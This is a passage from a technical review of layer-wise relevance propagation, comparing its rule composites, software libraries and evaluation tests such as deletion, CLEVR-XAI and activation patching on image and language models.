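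No composite is best for every network. In 2017, Montavon and colleagues reported that the alpha-beta rule with alpha 2 and beta 1 worked well on CaffeNet, but that alpha 1 and beta 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) uses the z-plus rule in all convolutions because that rule gives the least noise. The exception is its example pictures for the object detector YOLOv6, which use the gamma rule because it was also stable and matched the model's behaviour better.

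### One name for several composites

The composite came to be regarded as best practice largely through *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019), but papers that cite its recommendation describe it differently. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, describes it as LRP-0 in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, with a variant that adds the flat rule in the lowest layers. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) calls it LRP-CMP and describes it as combining the LRP-0, epsilon and gamma rules for different types of layer.

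These descriptions can lead to opposite conclusions. In the small network, $x_1$ has a relevance of 2 when LRP-0 is followed by the alpha-beta rule with alpha 1 and beta 0, but −1 when it is followed by the gamma rule at 0.25. If a paper's method is described only as the best-practice composite, readers can't tell whether an input with positive relevance would have had negative relevance under the other version.

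Some tasks have no agreed composite. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) says that object detectors have no best practice for LRP and uses the one for classifiers, with the epsilon rule in the deep layers and the z-plus rule in the convolutions of the main network.

### Searching for gamma

Pahde and colleagues also tested how much the size of gamma matters. They divided the layers of VGG-13, a smaller relative of VGG-16, into four groups: early, middle and late convolutions, and dense layers. Each group could have a gamma of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10, which makes $6^4 = 1{,}296$ combinations. They ran every combination with and without merging batch normalisation, 2,592 settings in all, and scored the maps by five criteria.

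A map's sensitivity to small disturbances in the image depended mainly on gamma in the early convolutions, while its sensitivity to the choice of class depended mostly on gamma in the dense layers. This supports the reasoning behind composites, since smoothing helps most near the pixels and class information is lost most easily near the output.

High gamma values in the early convolutions seemed to do well on deletion, location in the image and simplicity of the map. Otherwise, the best combination of values differed for each criterion, and the resulting maps looked different. Merging batch normalisation also changed which early-layer value worked best on the deletion test, so a gamma value tuned on one version of a network may be a poor choice for an equivalent version.

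A search like this can also be circular. If someone picks the setting that puts the most relevance inside the object's box, the maps are no longer independent evidence that the network uses the object.

Nyiri and Gibaru remove the denominators from LRP-0 and divide only by the number of inputs, which avoids dividing by small numbers and leaves no parameter to tune. In the small network, their formula gives 4 and 12, or a quarter and three quarters of the total. But without the denominators, the map depends on how the weights are scaled. If we multiply the weights into $h_1$ by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, the network computes the same score, but the map becomes 112 and 66, and $x_1$ now ranks first. LRP-0, gamma and z-plus maps don't change, because the factor of 10 cancels in each fraction.

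### Starting signals

The backward pass can start from the logit, the class probability, a fixed value of 1 (a one-hot signal, with zeros for all other classes) or the difference between two logits. If the small network has a second class with a logit of $g = h_1 = 3$, the softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.73.

| Starting signal | LRP-0: x1, x2 | z-plus: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the first class, 4 | −4, 8 | 2.67, 1.33 |
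| Its probability, 0.73 | −0.73, 1.46 | 0.49, 0.24 |
| Fixed value of 1 | −1, 2 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Both logits, 4 and −3 | −6, 7 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Fixed values of 1 and −1 | −1.67, 1.67 | 0, 0 |

The first three options produce maps that differ only in scale, so the maps look identical once each is scaled to its own maximum. However, if the class has a negative logit, starting from the logit reverses all the signs compared with starting from 1.

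Starting from both logits instead explains why the first class scored higher than the second. Under LRP-0, $x_1$ now counts more strongly against the first class, because it lowers $f$ and raises $g$. Using the difference $f - g$ also solves a problem with explaining a single logit, because the difference stays the same if every logit rises by the same amount.

Under z-plus, both classes get all their support from $h_1$, so their maps have the same proportions. Starting from 1 for one class and −1 for the other therefore gives an empty map. Starting from 4 and −3 gives a faint copy of either class's map, which does not show what distinguishes the classes.

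An object detector has many outputs, since it predicts a class and a position for each of many boxes. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* starts from the class probabilities of the detected objects and leaves out the coordinates. A user can still explain either one detection at a time or all detections of a class together. The second option combines the relevance for every car in a street into one map, so a bright wheel on one car may have supported the detection of another.

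### From relevance values to a picture

Propagation can stop before it reaches the pixels. Using photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) show in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* that the stopping layer determines both the resolution of the map and what its values refer to. In VGG-16, stopping after the last pooling layer leaves a 7 by 7 grid. Such a map can show roughly where the evidence is, but it can't distinguish an object's outline from its texture.

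Stopping early can also give an explanation in terms of a concept instead of pixels. Samek and colleagues suggest doing this by adding up the relevance of a group of hidden neurons that represents the concept. The method requires keeping the channels separate, whereas excitation backprop usually adds them up at the layer where it stops.

A colour image has three relevance values per pixel, and a heatmap needs one. Pahde and colleagues added them up for photographs. For a dataset of questions about artificial scenes, they squared the positive values before adding them and ignored the negative ones. They also tried taking the largest absolute value. Suppose that one pixel has relevances of 3, −2 and −1 in its three channels and another has 1 in each:

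| Way of combining channels | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 3 |
| Sum of squared positive values | 9 | 3 |
| Largest absolute value | 3 | 1 |

The first pixel disappears from the summed map and is the brightest in the other two. Only the sum conserves relevance, but it can hide a strong response to a pixel's colour and so fail to show that the network used the pixel at all.

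The result can also depend on whether pixels are ranked by signed relevance or by its absolute value. Nyiri and Gibaru blacked out all but the top-ranked pixels of modified handwritten digits and ran a small classifier on the resulting images. When they ranked pixels by signed relevance, accuracy fell as they increased the share of pixels kept from about 20% to 80%. They concluded that pixels with negative relevance matter too. With their own method and a ranking by absolute value, 5% of the pixels were enough for an accuracy above 98% on every digit. At smaller percentages, the signed ranking did better. Absolute values are therefore a reasonable way to find the pixels a network uses, but they remove the distinction between evidence for and against the class.

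If each map's colours are scaled to its own largest value, a score of 0.04 and a score of 4 can produce equally bright maps. Using one scale for a whole set of images keeps the difference visible but may leave the weak maps almost blank. Nyiri and Gibaru consider heatmaps too dependent on such settings and prefer to show the top 1%, 5% or 10% of pixels as a mask. The mask shows which pixels rank highest but hides how much relevance each one has.

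### Networks that compute the same function

Implementation invariance is the requirement that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same explanations. Methods that use only the gradient of the whole function meet this requirement automatically, as do methods that only observe outputs, such as occlusion.

To test the LRP rules, we can add a step to the small network. The network now computes $u = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $v = x_1$ first, and then $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(u - v)$. This doesn't change $h_1$ or the output, because $u - v = x_1 + x_2$.

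| Rule, used in every layer | Original: x1, x2 | With the extra step: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −4, 8 | −4, 8 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | −0.8, 3.6 | −0.8, 3.4 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.92, 2.08 | 2.32, 1.68 |
| z-plus | 2.67, 1.33 | 3.2, 0.8 |

LRP-0 passes because it equals gradient times input in a ReLU network. The gamma rule reverses the order of the inputs. Under z-plus, $v$ gets no relevance because it lowers $h_1$, so all 4 units go through $u$ and are split 4 to 1 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, in proportion to their contributions to $u$. With $u = x_1 + 10x_2$ and $v = 9x_2$, z-plus gives 0.67 to $x_1$ and 3.33 to $x_2$. Other extra steps can change the map further.

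*Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey, states that LRP fails implementation invariance because discrete gradients do not follow the chain rule. A discrete gradient is a ratio of finite changes, such as a neuron's output divided by its sum. The claim is right for LRP-0 with S-shaped activation functions but wrong for LRP-0 with ReLUs. The gamma and z-plus rules also fail implementation invariance, but because they change the weights.

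Rules for products have the same weakness. Suppose a network multiplies three signals and splits relevance evenly at each multiplication. If it computes $(ab)c$, then $a$ and $b$ each get a quarter of the relevance and $c$ gets half, but if it computes $a(bc)$, then $a$ gets half.

Pahde and colleagues recommend canonization as the remedy. It would work for the extra step, because two consecutive weighted sums can be merged into one. But if $u$ and $v$ each had a ReLU, the merging formula would no longer apply, even though the ReLUs would have no effect on inputs that are never negative. Canonization removes the differences its author anticipated, but the same function can always be written in other ways.

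### Moving the zero point

Kindermans and colleagues pointed out a simpler change that affects even LRP-0. Adding a constant to every input and adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate leaves that layer's neuron values, and therefore the network's predictions, the same, but it can change the map.

Subtracting 3 from both inputs of the small network turns 2 and 1 into −1 and −2. The hidden neurons keep their values if $h_1$ gets a bias of 6 and $h_2$ a bias of −3:

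| Change to the inputs | New inputs | LRP-0 | Box rule in the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1 | −4, 8 | 3.2, 0.8 |
| Add 1 | 3, 2 | −6, 16 | 3.2, 0.8 |
| Subtract 3 | −1, −2 | 2, −16 | 3.2, 0.8 |

The gradient is −2 and 8 in every row, but LRP-0 multiplies it by inputs whose signs have changed. In the last row, the relevance of each input changes sign, and the biases receive the missing 18 units. Using z-plus in both layers would leave the last map empty, because the only positive contribution to $h_1$ comes from its bias.

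The box rule gives the same map when the inputs are shifted, provided that the limits of the range shift with them, because it uses each value's distance from those limits. The w-squared and flat rules also give the same map, because they ignore the input values. Rescaling an input and correcting its weights would change the result of the w-squared rule, but not of the box or flat rules. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* gives this independence from image normalisation as a reason for using the flat rule in the first layer, and describes the loss of accuracy as minimal.

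### Should an explanation depend on the implementation?

The map arguably should change with the implementation. Pahde and colleagues point out that LRP describes how messages pass through a particular network, so its results depend on the network's structure by design. Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, so explanations of how they compute it should differ too.

This is convincing for hidden neurons. Setting $v$ to zero in the network with the extra step raises the score from 4 to 8, whereas the original network has no $v$ to change. Someone who wants to edit or prune the network needs relevance values that reflect this difference.

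The argument is much weaker for a map of the inputs. Any change to $x_1$ or $x_2$ has exactly the same effect on both networks' outputs, so no experiment on the inputs could show that 2.67 is right for one network and 3.2 for the other. The two numbers measure how much of the excitation reaching the output passed through $x_1$, which depends on each network's wiring, but readers of a heatmap usually take them to measure evidence in the image.

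One defence of LRP-0's behaviour on the shifted inputs is that the rule compares each input with zero, so moving zero changes the comparison. Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on any reference point as correct behaviour unless the researcher fails to state the reference or claims that the result is the only valid one. This defence is fair if someone chose zero for a reason, but in an image classifier zero is usually just the colour that the normalisation subtracted.

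Changes in the map are hardest to defend when they come from the handling of batch normalisation. The software can either pass relevance through the layer unchanged or merge the layer with the convolution. The trained network can run the same operations on the same numbers in both cases, so the map changes only because the software places the boundary between layers differently.

### Software

Four libraries come up often in this literature. Captum is a general explanation library for PyTorch, and iNNvestigate is an older toolbox. Zennit, also for PyTorch, specialises in LRP and related methods. LXT applies AttnLRP's rules to transformers.

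Zennit users choose a composite, either a preset such as EpsilonPlus or one of their own. Separate components called canonizers merge batch normalisation and allow the rules to be applied to skip connections. According to *Always Keep Your Promises*, Captum and iNNvestigate make it hard to customise LRP, though this assessment comes from Zennit's developers and dates from 2021. Users are more likely to accept a library's default rules when they are hard to customise.

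A software default can determine which method someone is using. Applying the epsilon rule with a constant of $10^{-9}$ to every layer of a ReLU network gives gradient times input, to within rounding error. In the small network, this is −4 and 8. If the hidden layer were a convolution, EpsilonPlus with the same constant would use z-plus there and return 2 and 2, and a paper could report either result as "LRP".

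LXT has a different limitation. It works by replacing parts of a model, so each type of model needs its own adapted copy. At the end of 2025, it supported a fixed list that included Llama, Gemma, Qwen, BERT, GPT-2 and image transformers.

### Rules for operations instead of layers

DynamicLRP, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises*, is meant to remove the need to adapt LRP to each new architecture. To compute gradients, deep-learning libraries record every calculation in a computation graph, whose nodes are elementary operations such as additions, matrix products and reshapings. DynamicLRP goes through the same graph from output to input and applies a relevance rule at each node. New architectures mostly combine old operations in new ways, so a limited set of rules should cover them.

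The graph stores only the values needed to compute the gradient. The derivative of $a + b$ is 1 with respect to both terms, so the library doesn't keep $a$ and $b$, but a relevance rule needs them to calculate each term's share. DynamicLRP therefore creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds an operation that did store its values. It then recalculates $a$ and $b$ from those values, divides the relevance between them and passes it through the nodes it had skipped.

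The software has rules for 47 operations. Its developers checked 15 models for images, text, audio and combinations of these, including the state-space model Mamba. The rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 nodes, or 99.92%. The other 25 nodes belonged to two operations, a variant of splitting an array (24 nodes) and a form of weight normalisation (1 node).

They then compared it with specialised software on the kind of removal test used for AttnLRP, where a larger area between the two curves is better:

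| Network | Software | Score | Maps per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformer (ViT-B-16) | AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| Image transformer (ViT-B-16) | DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| VGG-16 | Zennit | 1.69 | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG-16 | DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |

On VGG-16, Zennit was slightly better at finding the most relevant pixels, but DynamicLRP led because it was better at finding the least relevant ones. On questions about short texts, the token with the most relevance was inside the correct answer for 93.7% of examples with RoBERTa and 95.1% with Flan-T5.

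The results show that one program can match specialised ones, but users still have to choose the rules. For the image transformer, the developers set gamma to 130 in convolutions and 0.001 in dense layers, and sent no relevance through the softmax. For Flan-T5, they switched on AttnLRP's rules for attention. Coverage of 99.92% means that nearly every node has a rule, but it doesn't measure whether those rules are appropriate.

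Applying LRP to single operations can also change what a familiar rule does. Suppose that $h_1$ has a bias of −1, so its contributions of 2 and 1 and its bias add up to 2. LRP-0 for the whole layer gives the inputs $3/2$ of the neuron's relevance and the bias $-1/2$. If the graph adds the bias in a separate step, and that step splits relevance in proportion to absolute values, as in the paper's example of an addition, the inputs get $3/4$, half as much as before, and the bias gets $1/4$.

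The paper also shows how easily details get lost. Its text pairs the image transformer with one image dataset and VGG-16 with another, but the captions of its results swap the datasets.

### What a paper has to state

Sarpong and Commey end their 2026 survey with a checklist for studies that use attribution maps, which they offer as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. Its ten items ask for:

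1. the model and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature, and how the values were processed for display
3. the reference input
4. what it means for a feature to be absent
5. the path or sampling strategy
6. which mathematical properties the method has
7. approximation errors and random seeds
8. the result of a randomisation test
9. a measure of accuracy and one of stability
10. known ways in which the method can fail

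The first two items cover the starting signal and most display choices. But none of the ten items covers the propagation rule, although the survey lists the conservation rule among the five choices that define a method. Its two worked examples are for Shapley values and integrated gradients, which items 3 to 5 describe almost completely. An LRP study could report all ten items without giving readers enough information to reproduce any of its maps.

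For LRP, the missing information fits into a short table. These entries describe one possible setup for VGG-16:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule and parameters for each layer | LRP-0 in dense layers, gamma 0.25 in convolutions |
| Rule at the pixels | Box rule, with black and white after normalisation as limits |
| Stabilising constant | 10⁻⁹, the same for all layers |
| Biases | Included in the denominators, their relevance not passed on |
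| Other layers | Max pooling gives all relevance to the largest input |
| Changes to the network | None, or batch normalisation merged before propagation |
| Starting signal | Logit of the correct class, zero for the others |
| Stopping layer and channels | Pixels, channels added up |
| Display | Signed values, scaled to the largest absolute value in each image |
| Software | Name, version and any changed defaults |

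A paper that uses the alpha-beta rule should include the formula, because the rule has two sign conventions, and specify what happens at neurons without negative contributions. A ResNet needs a rule for additions, and a transformer needs rules for attention, normalisation and gates.

It would also help to report the sum of the map next to the score it explains, with the share that went to biases. This takes one line and would show a doubled total from average pooling or a layer that the software skipped. Neither is visible in a heatmap scaled to its own maximum.

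## What tests of the maps show

Researchers have compared maps with things they can measure separately, such as the drop in the score when they delete part of a picture. They do this because neither a full list of settings nor conservation shows that the rules were well chosen. The list only makes a map reproducible, and rules that contradict each other conserve the same total.

### Deleting regions in order of relevance

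Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, took a test that the founding paper had used on binary inputs and extended it to colour photographs. They replace small regions of a picture one after another, starting with the region that the map ranks highest, and record the class score after each step. If $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ replacements, the result for $L$ steps is the average drop in the score:

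$$\frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right)$$

They then average the drop in score over many pictures. A larger drop means the map was better at finding the regions the score depends on.

In the small network, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 2, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 8. By this standard, LRP-0 gives $x_1$ the wrong sign, since it assigns it −4. The z-plus rule gets both signs right but ranks the inputs in the wrong order. The gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ gets the signs and order right, but its values of 1.92 and 2.08 make the two inputs look almost equally important.

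However, the result of a deletion test depends only on the order in which the map ranks the inputs. LRP-0 and the gamma rule both remove $x_2$ first, so the output goes from 4 to −4 to 0, and the average drop is (0 + 8 + 4)/3 = 4. The z-plus rule removes $x_1$ first, so the output goes from 4 to 2 to 0, and the average drop is 2. The test correctly penalises z-plus for its order, but it can't detect the wrong sign under LRP-0 or the wrong sizes under the gamma rule.

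The result also depends on the replacement value. Suppose we use 1.5, the midpoint of the range from 0 to 3 that we assumed for the box rule. The output then rises to 5 if we replace only $x_1$, to 7 if we replace only $x_2$, and to 6 if we replace both.

| Rule | x1, x2 | Average drop, replacing with 0 | Average drop, replacing with 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −4, 8 | 4 | −1.67 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.92, 2.08 | 4 | −1.67 |
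| z-plus | 2.67, 1.33 | 2 | −1 |

Now z-plus has the best result, although the network and the maps have not changed. The negative sign that LRP-0 gives $x_1$ is also right by this standard, because moving $x_1$ to 1.5 raises the output. A region of a photograph has no obvious value that means "absent", so testers have to choose a replacement, such as black, grey, random colours or a blurred copy.

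Whatever replaces the removed pixels, the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data. Arras and colleagues warn that the network's predictions for such pictures can be unreliable. A photograph covered in coloured squares might lose its "cat" score because the cat's ears are gone, or because the edges of the squares look like something else. The Remove and Retrain test is meant to avoid this by deleting the top-ranked pixels from all the training pictures and training a new network on them. But the new network may learn to use evidence that the old one did not. If a cat's ears and whiskers are equally informative and the original network used only the ears, a correct map would mark the ears. The retrained network could switch to the whiskers and stay just as accurate, which would make the correct map look worthless.

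Arras and colleagues point out that a brute-force search for the most damaging order in which to delete regions gives the best possible result in a deletion test, and that this order is itself a valid explanation, related to occlusion. LRP can at best match that result with much less computation. A deletion test therefore measures how well a map predicts the effect of deletion, and someone who wants to know only that effect could delete the regions directly, given enough computing time.

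In 2015, Samek and colleagues compared LRP with sensitivity analysis and deconvolution on three large collections of photographs. They used the alpha-beta rule with alpha 2 and beta 1, and the epsilon rule with constants of 0.01 and 100. They took these settings from the founding paper without tuning them. They concluded that LRP gave better explanations than the two older methods. Their comparison doesn't settle which LRP rule is best, and later deletion tests gave conflicting results, with the epsilon rule doing well on CIFAR-10 but badly on ResNet-50.

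### Pictures in which the relevant object is known

Arras and colleagues made a dataset, CLEVR-XAI, in which they know where the evidence should be, so they could test maps without altering pictures. It contains 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 cubes, balls and cylinders on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" For 39,761 simple questions, a single object determines the answer, and the program that drew the scene supplies that object's exact outline. Another 100,000 questions involve several objects, such as everything to the left of a cube.

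They trained a network on separate scenes from the same generator. Four convolutional layers process the picture, and an LSTM processes the question. Dense layers then combine the question with every pair of positions in the picture, and further dense layers output one of 28 answers. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

They scored each map in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total that lies on the target object. For rank accuracy, if the object covers $K$ pixels, they take the $K$ highest-ranked pixels and count what share of them lie on the object. The average target covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so a perfectly even map would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. These are the averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly:

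| Method | Mass on the target | Rank accuracy for the target | Mass on all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP: z-plus, box rule at the pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation backprop: z-plus in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The first two methods differ only in the rule for the first layer, so the box rule accounts for the extra 0.05. Integrated gradients put as much of its total attribution on objects as LRP did, but more of it on the wrong objects.

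Arras and colleagues also tried other LRP settings, which they rank without giving scores. Using the epsilon rule in the last three layers and z-plus in the layers below was either as good as using z-plus throughout or slightly worse. Extending the epsilon rule to all the dense layers was consistently worse, and using it in every layer did very poorly. Merging batch normalisation into the neighbouring layers did not help.

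Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the three colour channels for each method and reported the one with the best score. For LRP's mass accuracy, the best was the sum of the squared relevances, which removes the sign and exaggerates large values. If an object has one pixel with a relevance of 3 and the background has one with a relevance of 1, 75% of the relevance is on the object, but squaring raises this to 90%. LRP's 0.85 is therefore not a share of the network's score. They also chose each method's settings on the same questions they used for the reported results, which made a large difference for some methods. Integrated gradients would have scored 0.27 instead of 0.71 with a black reference image.

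The test assumes that the network uses the same part of the image that a person would. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object in question. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 for these, hardly higher than for all simple questions, which suggests that the assumption is reasonable here. The assumption fails when the network answers wrongly. In one example, the network called a yellow ball brown, and the maps marked a brown cylinder nearby. The LRP map scores 0 when measured against the outline of the ball, but it probably shows correctly what went wrong. Arras and colleagues left out wrong answers for this reason.

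Even for correct answers, a perfect score might not be desirable. A network could use an object's shadow, which lies outside the outline, to identify its shape. It may also need to use other balls to identify the tiny cyan one. A high score also doesn't mean that the map explains the answer. As Samek and colleagues had pointed out, a map that covers the whole of a handwritten 3 locates the digit perfectly but doesn't show what distinguishes it from an 8.

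The success of z-plus is surprising given the evidence that its maps barely depend on the class. Arras and colleagues say they could not confirm that this harms the maps, and suggest it may matter only in very deep networks, although Sixt and colleagues had observed it in a network with six layers. But CLEVR-XAI doesn't test whether the maps depend on the class. The question changes the activations in the dense layers, and z-plus multiplies by activations, so its map can change with the question without depending on the chosen answer. Such a map can still score perfectly, because the correct object would be the same ball if we explained the score for "rubber" instead of "metal".

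### Replacing activations inside language models

The tests so far concern maps of the input. Researchers can measure the effect of a hidden neuron or layer directly by activation patching. They run a model on two prompts, copy the activation of one component from the second run into the first, and record how the output changes. This needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching takes less computation because it estimates the effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient.

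Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. This coefficient, $\rho$, is a component's relevance divided by its activation, which the backward pass computes anyway. If the component's activation is $a$ in the first run and $a'$ in the second, the estimated effect is

$$(a' - a)\,\rho$$

We can try this in the small network by treating the inputs as the components and zero as the new activation. The table compares the estimates with the measured change in the output:

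| Replacement | Measured | Gradient or LRP-0 | Gamma, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 2 to 0 | −2 | +4 | −1.92 |
| x2 from 1 to 0 | −8 | −8 | −2.08 |

LRP-0 can't improve on the gradient here because the two are equal in a ReLU network. The gamma rule is nearly right for $x_1$ but badly wrong for $x_2$. In a transformer, LRP also differs from the gradient at other layers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold attention weights constant and treat normalisation, activation functions and gates the same way AttnLRP does.

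One study tested LRP on 100 pairs of prompts. The first prompt in each pair was a sentence such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", which a model should complete with "Anna", and the second swapped the two names. The study used activation patching to measure effects on the difference between the logits of the two names. Across eight models with up to 7 billion parameters, the LRP estimates agreed better with these measurements than the gradient estimates did. The improvement was largest for the outputs of MLP blocks and for the residual stream, the running sum to which each block of a transformer adds its output. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.956 for LRP and 0.006 for the gradient.

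This is strong evidence that the gradient is unreliable in such a model and that LRP's rules for transformers can fix the problem. Copying an activation from a real prompt also avoids inventing a replacement value, though the model may never produce that combination of old and new activations. But the correlation would be the same if every estimate were twice as large, so it doesn't show whether the estimated effects are the right size. The estimate also uses the coefficient rather than the relevance itself, so it could be accurate even if the relevances didn't add up to the output.

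Jantsch and colleagues made a similar comparison for Layer-wise Target Propagation, their method with adjustable weights for the paths through a transformer. They measured the effect of each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B on the same kind of sentence. The correlation between the method's scores and the measured effects was 0.80, and the two rankings shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among the heads with a real effect, the signs always agreed and the rank correlation was 0.905. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them have almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise.

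Their method was far from conserving relevance. It scored 0.73 on a measure of the gap between the sum of the input map and the logit, where 0 means an exact match. Gradient times input scored 1.01. So a map can agree well with interventions even when its sum doesn't match the logit.

Jantsch and colleagues also removed components in order of their scores and, separately, kept only the top-ranked ones. On the task of completing factual statements, their method did better than every alternative they tried. On the sentences with two names, ranking attention heads by the size of their activations did slightly better, with a combined score of 92.9 against 86.9. They attribute this partly to their method explaining a logit instead of a probability. Some heads raise the probability of the right name by suppressing other names, and the logit of the right name doesn't reflect that. They didn't compare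 their method with RelP, so these results don't show which of those two is more accurate.

The main advantage of Layer-wise Target Propagation over activation patching is speed. On a dataset of questions about longer texts, it took 129 seconds, compared with about an hour and a half for activation patching.

A more demanding use is to choose neurons that will change what a model does. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) look for small sets of neurons whose activations they can shift to make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without any examples in the prompt. They estimate each neuron's effect using a gradient modified by LRP's rules, much as RelP does, and pick the neurons with the largest estimates. They then refine the choice of neurons and the size of each shift over many steps.

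Ernst and colleagues also tested the modified and ordinary gradients without the refinement. Across three models, two kinds of task and two sizes of neuron set, the modified gradient gave higher accuracy in 7 of 12 cases and lower accuracy in 5. Its average was 76%, against 72% for the ordinary gradient. With the refinement, the average rose to 93%. The benefit of the modified gradient was therefore modest and uneven, although Ernst and colleagues describe its contribution as consistent.

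They also found a limit on any such estimate. When they shifted single neurons in Llama 3.2, some of the 16 with the highest predicted benefit for translation lowered the score of the correct word. The effects also didn't grow in proportion to the shift, and the best shift for one neuron depended on what they did to another. A single coefficient per neuron can't represent this, just as one number per input couldn't represent the joint effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

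### Classifiers that rely on artefacts

Maps can also lead researchers to suspect that a classifier gives the right answer for the wrong reason. They name such classifiers after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, until an investigation in 1907 showed that he was reading the questioner's body language.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, LRP maps for a horse classifier related to bag-of-words models marked a line of text in the corner of the photographs. The classifier had learned to use this source tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. The researchers confirmed this independently of the maps by editing pictures. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after they removed the tag from its picture, and it classified a car as a horse after they pasted the tag into the car's picture.

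Nobody can inspect a map for each of a million pictures, so the same study introduced spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the maps for a class into groups. A person can then inspect a few typical maps from each group. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended the method to ImageNet and also examined classifiers of faces and skin lesions. For a case with a known answer, they coloured some handwritten digits of one class blue, so that a network could recognise them by colour instead of shape.

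To check whether a network responds to a suspected artefact, Anders and colleagues use a concept activation vector. They collect pictures with and without the artefact and train a linear classifier to tell them apart by the activations in a hidden layer. The classifier's weights give a direction in that layer, and the derivative of the class score along it shows whether the network responds to the artefact. This test doesn't use the relevance values, although the researchers used the maps to decide what to look for. They also intervene in two ways. One removes the artefact's direction from the activations without changing the rest of the network. The other adds the artefact to training pictures of every class and continues training, so that it no longer indicates one class. If the network relied on the artefact, its predictions for affected pictures should change.

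These checks make the discoveries convincing whichever propagation rule produced the maps. A map only has to point to the right part of the image, and a false alarm only leads to one extra experiment. For the same reason, the discoveries are weak evidence for a particular rule. They also don't show how many artefacts the maps missed, because nobody would have tested for those. Anders and colleagues cite work in which researchers manipulated a model to produce arbitrary maps without changing its predictions, so a map with no sign of an artefact doesn't prove that the classifier ignores artefacts. A person also still has to decide what counts as an artefact, and Anders and colleagues note that this depends on what the model is expected to do and on knowledge of the field.

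### Which rules the tests favour

The results for LRP rules from this section and earlier ones don't point to a single winner:

| Test | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, CIFAR-10 classifier | Epsilon 0.01 | Alpha 2, beta 1 |
| Deletion, image transformer | Gamma rule in dense layers | LRP-0 in dense layers |
| Location of the object, CLEVR-XAI | z-plus with the box rule | Epsilon rule in every layer |
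| Change of the explained class, image classifiers | LRP-0, composites | z-plus in every layer |
| Activation patching, language models | LRP rules for transformers | Ordinary gradient |

The test results agree most clearly on transformers, where LRP's special rules do better than the ordinary gradient under both activation patching and the removal tests for AttnLRP. The results don't show how best to treat attention weights, because RelP, which holds them constant, and AttnLRP, which passes relevance through them, both do well.

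For image networks, the results differ most for z-plus, which did best on CLEVR-XAI and worst when researchers changed the explained class. These results are compatible because CLEVR-XAI measures whether a map finds the object the network used, while the other test measures whether the map shows what that object contributed to a particular class. A composite with LRP-0 or the epsilon rule in only the last few layers is a reasonable compromise, since composites make maps more specific to the class and this one lowered CLEVR-XAI scores little, if at all. The pointing game doesn't help with this choice because its largest gain came from contrast, not from a different rule in the lower layers.

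The best setting can even differ between two uses of the same method. Jantsch and colleagues varied how their method splits weight between the paths that carry content (the values in attention and the signals in gated MLPs) and the paths that control it (queries, keys and gates). On a collection of factual statements, putting 50% to 70% of the weight on content worked best for ranking input tokens, but only about 20% worked best for ranking attention heads and neurons.
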